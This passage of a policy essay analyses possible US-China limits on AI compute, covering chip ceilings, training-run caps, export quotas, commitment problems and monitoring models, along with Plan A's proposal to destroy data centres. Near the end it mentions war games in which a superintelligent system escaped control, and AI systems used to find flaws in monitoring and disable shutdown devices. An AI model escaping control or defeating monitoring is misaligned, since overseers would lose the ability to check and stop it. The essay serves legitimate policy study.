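| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 to 1 |
| Ratio of 10 to 3 | 80 | 24 | 3.3 to 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 to 1 |
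| Equal headroom of 40 | 120 | 48 | 2.5 to 1 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Equal growth of 50% | 120 | 12 | 10 to 1 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.2 to 1 |
| No agreement, after a year | 200 | 12.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 4 to 1 |

Equal headroom and equal percentage growth both sound fair, but they favour different sides. Forty more units each would be a 50 per cent increase for the United States and a 500 per cent increase for China. Growth of 50 per cent each would keep the ratio at 10 to 1 but widen the absolute gap from 72 units to 108.

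Under both the 10 to 3 ratio and the headroom of 40 units, the American speed exceeds the Chinese speed by about 1.4, so the gap in capability would widen at about the same rate if China learned nothing from American work. But both countries would move faster under the headroom formula, so a government that feared the technology itself should prefer the ratio.

Most of these formulas divide speed between the two powers without reducing it much. In Gan's model, a racing leader whose compute doubles every six months reaches AI surpassing human scientists in 18 months. Holding compute constant lengthens that to about 32 months. Progress continues because better models speed up research on the same chips. An equal ceiling of 80 and the 10 to 3 ratio also give 32 months, since both leave the United States with 80 units. Letting the United States go straight to 120 units gives 26 months. Switching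 off American chips causes a much longer delay, giving 63 months at 20 units and 100 months at 8.

Equal compute would also leave the United States less time to react if it stopped. Gan finds that a follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the leader halted.

| Terms | Who gains | Who objects | What inspectors must count |
|---|---|---|---|
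| Freeze | The side that expected to lose ground | The side that expected to gain ground | Both stocks on the agreed date, then every replacement |
| Equal ceiling of 80 | China, if it can get the chips | The United States, which must wait | The American total at first, the Chinese total as it approaches 80 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | China, and anyone who fears the technology | The United States, which idles 60 units | Both totals, and the chips switched off |
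| Equal ceiling of 8 | Those who most want to slow down | The United States, which idles 72 units, and Chinese companies, which cannot grow | Both totals, with little room for error |
| Ratio of 10 to 3 | China, which may triple its stock | American hawks, and Chinese critics of second place | Both totals, equally carefully |
| Equal headroom of 40 | China | American hawks, and anyone who wants to slow down | New chips only |
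| Equal growth of 50% | The United States | China | Both starting stocks and all new chips |

A low ceiling is harder to check because small errors matter more. Four hidden units would be a 5 per cent violation of a ceiling of 80 and a 50 per cent violation of a ceiling of 8.

Headroom is the only one of these formulas that does not require the two governments to agree on how much compute each has at the start. A dispute of that kind stalled the Vienna troop talks. Headroom is also the easiest to monitor, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers tracking new production considerably easier than finding chips already sold. But a headroom limit would not cover existing hidden chips, and negotiators would need a separate rule for replacing worn-out chips.

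China might not be able to use a generous allowance. At 4.5 new units a year, and ignoring wear, it would need 16 years to reach a ceiling of 80, almost nine to use headroom of 40 and more than three to reach 24 under the ratio. The United States could therefore offer China formal parity without giving up much, as long as it kept its export controls, though Chinese negotiators would presumably recognize this.

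### A cap on each training run

Many proposals limit the computation in a single training run but not the stock of chips. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it in about four months, but a cluster of 10,000 would need more than three years. If only the leader has the larger cluster, the cap restrains only the leader. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, the smaller cluster reaches it in just over a day. Once both sides can reach the cap, it acts like an equal ceiling on the size of new models.

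Under a ceiling on the compute used in each training run, a leader with ten times its rival's chips could still train ten times as many models at the ceiling, so it would keep much of its advantage in research.

### A draft that gives up the American lead

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cap on each training run, along with rules on chips and research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and approve them in writing. Smaller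 runs would need no permission.

Both countries have already trained models above the cap. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models, since many are already public and nobody could recall them.

Scher and colleagues say that one of the agreement's drawbacks is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That is true of new models, because 1,000 H100s can reach the cap in 12 days and many Chinese companies have that many. But American companies would keep their better existing models, so the draft resembles a freeze in this respect.

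The rules on chips also favour each side in different ways. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site that inspectors monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are under their present owners, but smaller clusters might have to move into bigger ones. The draft does not limit either country's total computing power. The United States and China, the first members of the governing council, could jointly cap yearly chip production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Members could normally sell chips to each other, which would undo much of the present American export policy. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the whole council's consent, so Washington could block them.

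Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, helps spread training across many small sites, or improves the design and manufacture of AI chips. The ban on better chipmaking would keep China behind in the technology where it most needs to catch up. Beijing could buy foreign chips more freely than it can now, but it would still depend on them, and that dependence was one of its reasons for avoiding the H200.

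Under the draft, the United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to launch the first AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and its eventual development.

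Once the agreement was in force, inspectors would register the largest clusters first:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Deadline for registration | Time such a cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense, because they could break the cap fastest and are the hardest to hide. This would probably expose American sites first, since the United States has most of the largest clusters. The deadlines need more work, however, because the draft's legal text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, while the schedule allows two years for the smallest.

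### The American export quota

The United States already applies a ratio to China without an agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. An exporter must show that, for each product, the processing power it sends to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. It must also show that the exports will not delay American orders, have an American laboratory test each shipment, and list foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

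A 2 to 1 ratio in new chips can quickly reduce a 10 to 1 ratio in existing ones. If the United States had 80 units of an eligible chip and China had 8, adding 40 and 20 would bring them to 120 and 28, or 4.3 to 1. The effect is smaller if American companies mostly buy newer chips that China may not have, because those purchases do not raise the quota.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) estimate in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the rule could allow two million H200s to go to China. If the 80 American units stood for ten million chips of that power, two million would add 16 units to China's total, bringing it to 24, the same as under a ratio of 10 to 3. They would prefer Washington to aim for an advantage of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below the present level, which they put at between 9 and 12 to 1.

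John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants to allow exports only while total American compute is at least ten times China's. In the example, China could import nothing until American compute grew, and could reach 12 units once the United States had 120. The rule would have the same effect as equal percentage growth. It would also be very sensitive to bad data. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000. In the example's units, that difference equals three to five, compared with China's total stock of eight.

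The quota has had little effect so far. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing began admitting H200s case by case in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

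Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is 60,000 chips, or 7 per cent of the number approved. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, as Betz (2026) reported on 18 November in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt has raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement that Washington and Beijing negotiated.

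A ratio in a treaty would limit both sides' total compute, whereas the American quota limits only what one side sells. The quota does not cap American compute or Chinese production, and either government can stop the trade at any time. Chinese companies therefore cannot rely on the quota when they plan, and it gives Beijing nothing it could count as an American concession.

### Better algorithms

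Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An equal ceiling of 20 would take away three-quarters of the American stock. Better methods would make up for that loss in about 15 months if they improved threefold a year, and in about four months if they improved sixtyfold. The ceiling would also slow the search for better methods. If that search ran at half speed, as the square-root rule suggests, the recovery would take about 30 months at the threefold rate and eight months at the sixtyfold rate.

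The same trend would weaken a cap on each run. At the slower rate, Scher and colleagues would have to reduce their limit of 16 unmonitored chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They propose to ban research for this reason, though they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". Developers could also link many permitted clusters to train one model. Ten clusters of 16 chips, if they worked together efficiently, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, while one cluster would take two years.

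Under an equal compute ceiling, a country with better methods would still have more effective compute. If an American lead of seven months came entirely from better methods, and methods became three times as efficient each year, each American chip would do the work of about 1.9 Chinese ones. The United States would stay ahead until those methods spread.

### The split between training and use

A country divides its chips between research and serving customers. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed spends half its compute on making models more capable and 5 per cent on safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A limit on total compute would still allow a government to change this split. If the United States had to cut its compute from 80 units to 20 but raised the share for capability research from 50 to 90 per cent, its research compute would fall from 40 units to 18, and its research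 would slow by a third instead of a half. It would lose revenue, which a government in a race might accept.

Inspectors would therefore have to check how each side used its chips as well as how many it had. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that data centres keep records of their work and that inspectors re-run a sample of it on computers both sides trust. Another method is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry a model's answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think most of their methods need years of development, although giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for the missing technology.

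These methods become less useful as AI takes over AI research. To an inspector, a model designing better training methods would look like ordinary use. To detect this research, the inspector would need to see what the model was asked to do, which laboratories would consider a trade secret and governments might consider a military secret.

### Chips in third countries

The other 12 units in the example are in countries that may not have signed the agreement. If Chinese companies rented half of them, China would be able to use 14 units, and a frozen ratio of 10 to 1 would in practice be 5.7 to 1. American companies could also build abroad. A freeze that counted only the chips on each country's territory would encourage both sides to expand elsewhere.

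Sellers may not know where their chips end up. In December Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before, admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had reached China but said the company had not known. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that members of both parties want to know whether the government had contacted Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Scher and colleagues, whose cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, cite estimates that between 100,000 and one million H100s have been smuggled into China. Even 100,000 H100s could exceed that cap in less than three hours.

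Counting chips by user would be fairer than counting them by location, but inspectors would need the customer records of cloud companies around the world. Scher and colleagues instead propose bringing as many countries as possible into the agreement and denying chips to the rest. That would stop the 12 units from growing but would not bring the chips already in countries outside the agreement under inspection.

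## Whether an unequal agreement can hold without outside enforcement

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a formula and signed it. No outside body could force either of them to comply, so the agreement would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government would have to conclude, year after year, that complying served its interests better than cheating or leaving. The terms would fit the balance of power at signing, which would then start to shift.

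### The commitment problem

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things of value, there should always be some division of the disputed stake that leaves both states better off than fighting. One reason they may fail to agree on it is that neither can bind itself to respect the division later, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

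This example applies his model to invented numbers. Two states are competing for a stake worth 1 a year. Each values each future year 10 per cent less than the one before, so holding the whole stake for ever is worth 10. The leader would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a contest today, but by next year the follower will have caught up and the odds will be even. A contest, whether a war or an all-out race, lowers the leader's payoff by 2.

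If the leader forces the contest now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. If it waits, the follower can demand terms next year that leave the leader only 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, or 0.3 a year, the least it would accept. Even if the leader takes the whole stake this year, waiting gives it only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so it does better to force the contest now. Both states would prefer a permanent division of 0.7 a year for the leader and 0.3 for the follower to a contest now. But once the odds are even, the follower can get 0.7, and nothing forces it to keep an earlier promise to take 0.3.

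The leader in the example acts because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, though neither state misjudges the other or wants a fight. Fearon saw this fear in Germany in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but Fearon thought such a promise so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

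Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. He also described a slower cause, in which a state may prefer to fight because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Inspecting a rival's data centres for decades would be such a cost.

An AI limit can easily produce such a shift. Under a cap on training runs, Chinese companies would catch up to the cap while American ones waited there, and after a few years Beijing would negotiate the renewal as an equal. An American government that foresaw this might refuse to sign, or might sign and leave in the second year while it was still ahead. The side losing ground may also leave, as Russia showed when it suspended the CFE treaty in 2007, after NATO's expansion had upset the balance that the treaty's ceilings were based on.

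A related difficulty is that the chips and algorithms handed over under a catch-up clause strengthen the recipient in the next round of bargaining. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded. Fearon found that such bargains have to fail only if even the smallest possible concession would sharply change each side's odds of winning a war. A leader could therefore hand over chips in small batches and stop if the follower cheated.

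### When moving first pays

Another commitment problem arises when moving first gives an advantage, even if the balance of power stays the same. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that state A would win a contest 70 per cent of the time if it moved first and 40 per cent if its rival moved first, and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the stake in any contest. A will not keep an agreement that gives it less than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the stake. Its rival, which wins 60 per cent of the time when it moves first, will not keep one that gives it less than 0.5. These shares add up to 1.1, so no division gives both states enough to keep the agreement, although both would prefer many divisions to a contest.

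States that deal with each other repeatedly usually discourage cheating by punishing it later. That fails if the cheated state might never recover, as many people fear would happen if a rival built superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence.

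*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building enforceable rules into AI chips, offers a way to compare the stability of agreements. A state that defects raises its chance of winning the race, but both states lose the reduction in catastrophic risk. The most stable agreement is therefore the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. Agreements are also more stable when they reduce the risk to both sides by more.

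### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan, whose model of catch-up times appeared earlier, also calculates when two governments would keep a pause without outside enforcement. Each chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. In his baseline, survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control of the future is worth 4, split equally unless only one country advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

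| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries do better pausing than racing, but each does better still by cheating if the other complies. Without monitoring, both would race.

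Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would make against a cheater. The response window, w, is the time the other side has to act before the answer comes too late. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater that is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

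At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. That rate gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time.

Both countries must also prefer monitored cooperation to racing. Gan assumes that monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Before that loss, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The agreement can hold if that is enough monitoring to deter cheating, which in the baseline requires a window of at least 6.9 months.

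The victim of a breakout must also want to respond. In the baseline it does, because restarting the race is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. Even when all the conditions hold, the pause is only one possible result, because both governments still race if each expects the other to cheat.

A 32 per cent chance of detection seems very low for a treaty that protects a country's survival. It is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would require monitoring that costs 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay. Gan's result therefore depends on governments caring about the average outcome. Officials who care more about the worst case would demand much more inspection than is necessary in the model.

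### Why the time runs out

Companies can keep installing chips during a pause on capability research. In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same during the pause, but a follower that broke out of the pause later would have more chips and close the gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
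|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. An official watching only the capability gap would see no reason for the agreement to fail then.

In Gan's equations, only growth in compute shortens the catch-up time. A pause that also froze both countries' stocks of chips would therefore keep that time from shrinking, which is a strong argument for combining the two limits. But unused methods can build up too. Tom Davidson points out in his Forethought essay that under Plan A companies would go on inventing algorithms while the governments banned the dangerous ones. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods almost at once.

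Terms that make an agreement more attractive to the follower can also make it end sooner. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would need 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. That would cost about 2.35, which is too much for the agreement to start. It could start if monitoring cost half as much. Smaller transfers have smaller effects. If the follower depended on the leader for 61 per cent of its progress instead of 81 per cent, it could be trusted to keep the agreement until month 8.

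An agreement between equals is even harder to sustain, because any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no such agreement can hold at the baseline cost. If the decisive lead is 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4.

Other kinds of compensation can make the agreement last longer. The baseline gives each country half the control that remains after a race. If the follower could expect 55 per cent, it would have more to lose by cheating, and the agreement would last until month 25.7. With 45 per cent it would last only until month 10.8. A leader seeking the follower's consent would therefore do better to offer things that raise the follower's stake in the agreement without speeding up a breakout. Money, trade and a guaranteed role in governing AI would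 all be safer to offer than chips.

### What the date depends on

Gan presents month 18.9 as the result of chosen inputs, and the model is useful mainly for showing which inputs matter.

| Change to the baseline | Period in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | Until month 10.9 |
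| Compute doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| The leader's breakout also gets faster as compute grows | Until month 12.4 |
| Racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe | Months 6.1 to 10.4 |
| Racing carries a 28 per cent risk of catastrophe | Until month 0.1 |

The last two rows use the risks from Gan's simulations instead of the baseline risks. If racing is very dangerous, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather do nothing than join a race that will probably kill everyone. Its threat to respond is then not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. If racing is much safer, cooperation brings too little benefit to justify the monitoring. Fear of AI therefore makes governments more willing to sign an agreement, but too much fear makes them less willing to punish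 violations.

Several other assumptions in Gan's model favour the agreement. Monitoring never produces a false alarm, and everyone believes what it finds. The two governments know each other's payoffs, although the real governments disagree today about who is gaining. Some assumptions work against it, such as that the governments choose only once. Real governments could renew the agreement every year and would have a reputation to protect.

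The model also treats catching up with the paused leader as a decisive victory. In Gan's simulation, if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader. But the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. If only that milestone matters, the follower has little reason to cheat, and the main danger is a breakout by the leader. Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to such a breakout.

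Plan A would pause AI capability from 2035 to 2040. It projects that the world's compute will grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year during the pause, far more slowly than in Gan's baseline. China would have nearly caught up by then, so Gan's formula for equal countries roughly applies. If 12 months of progress is a decisive lead, the formula implies that the agreement would hold for about 31 months at the middle of that growth range. It would last the full five years only at the slowest rate.

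### What inspection gives away

Gan counts monitoring as an expense, like salaries and equipment. He notes that this leaves out the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's 2020 explanation of why arms control is so rare. They argued that transparency that would assure one state of another's compliance can also threaten the security of the state that provides it. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is obeying the rules also learns where it is and something about what it does.

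With Gan's figures, it would take little for this to matter. A unit of monitoring costs each country 27, and at the start of the pause the agreement fails if that cost rises above 47 for either one. A government that considered the exposure three-quarters as costly as the inspection itself would put the total just over 47 and refuse. Both governments have to accept the monitoring, so the outcome depends on the more fearful one.

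With inspection, as with a shared assessment of who is ahead, each country would fear exposing something different. A method leaked through inspection of an American laboratory would speed up China and shorten the response window that inspection was meant to protect. China, with a tenth of the American stock, would lose a larger share of its industry for each site that an enemy found and destroyed. In the Cold War the weaker side guarded its secrets more closely, as when the Soviet Union rejected Open Skies, but American companies have far more commercial secrets in their data centres than the US Air Force had in its silos.

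Better tracking of chips does not remove the difficulty either. Scott Alexander writes at Astral Codex Ten that under Plan A the two governments would order chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the world has 100 units of compute, of which China owns 8, the untraced 1.5 units would equal almost a fifth of the Chinese stock. If legal compute were frozen, the untraced chips would stay important for years. If it kept growing, they would soon be trivial, but the growth would leave less time to respond to a violation.

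A leader could also try to make its advantage less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state whose AI would let it violate other countries' sovereignty could convince them that it will not. The state could train its models to follow rules that require respect for that sovereignty. But training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and nobody has yet found a way to prove to a rival what a model will do. The paper suggests that stronger forms of restraint may be possible if several countries adopt them together.

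### Destroying each other's compute

Plan A tries to solve the commitment problem by making the gains from the agreement reversible. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep working. If either country caught the other breaking the agreement, it would stop the messages and destroy its rival's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

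Fearon describes the risk that a state that grows stronger under an agreement will later exploit its new strength. Here, the follower could not exploit its new chips, because the leader could take them away, but the leader could not take back published research.

Davidson doubts that bombing a cheating country's data centres would stop it in time. With so much compute in the world, the country might need only days to build superintelligence, and it could copy its models and methods elsewhere before the bombs fell. It might also have millions of AI systems as capable as human experts searching for flaws in the monitoring. It could disable the shutdown devices and fly in troops to defend the sites. Enforcement would be harder still with more countries. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would depend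 on China to destroy the second group.

Davidson worries most that the victim of cheating would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it strikes first. Here, a country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own, so the same logic discourages it from punishing a cheater. The cheater would already be ahead, and the loss would be immediate and enormous. Chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, they might make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to loosen controls on selling its chips, and Davidson expects far greater pressure against destroying them.

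Gan's payoffs support this worry. A country that responds to a breakout gets 1.0 instead of 0.6, on a scale where a successful pause is worth 2.5. If responding also meant losing data centres worth more than that 0.4 gain, the country would do nothing, and a rival that knew this would not be deterred.

Davidson suggests that governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would contradict Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

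It would also worsen the opposite problem to the one Davidson fears, that nobody would use the weapon when they should. In the discussion of the critique of *AI 2040*, 1a3orn worried that somebody would use it when they shouldn't. China might decide that its economy depended less on chips than America's and destroy both countries' data centres to gain an advantage. An unstable American president might do it for no good reason. Leaders would be accepting a definite danger from their main rival to reduce a diffuse and uncertain one from AI.

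1a3orn adds that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, since radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can see it. Governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether an AI agreement had failed. This objection is serious because a false alarm would do so much damage that governments would want to be nearly certain, and Davidson's timetable leaves them no time for that.

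*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls both critics' objections constructive. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the agreement would grow stronger over time, because each year the two economies would have more to lose from going back to where they were in 2029.

That is a good reason to expect neither country to leave openly, but it protects less well against secret cheating. The growing loss that discourages a government from leaving also discourages it from punishing a violation, so a country that expected its rival not to respond would find cheating more tempting over time.

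Kokotajlo has some evidence that governments would act if they were frightened enough. His group has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number, though not most, the players representing the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, usually too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped control. The players were volunteers who lost nothing by shutting down a data centre, so the games probably overstate how readily a real government would do it.

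Some participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* raised a case in which destroying data centres would not enforce the agreement. If researchers found a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on few chips, both governments could run it in secret. The agreement would then hold only if each feared the result enough to refuse to use the method, even knowing that the other might. That requires much more conviction than signing a treaty with inspections.

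Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted one another, and whose governments were spying on one another, worked together every day. He told 80,000 Hours that he does not imagine a treaty that the two countries sign and then leave to inspectors. With daily contact, the two governments could settle small disputes before they became reasons to leave, which would help make up for the missing procedures that 1a3orn complained about. But the wartime alliance had a common enemy, and it fell apart within a few years of Germany's defeat. A successful AI pause would prevent the disasters that might keep both governments afraid enough to cooperate.
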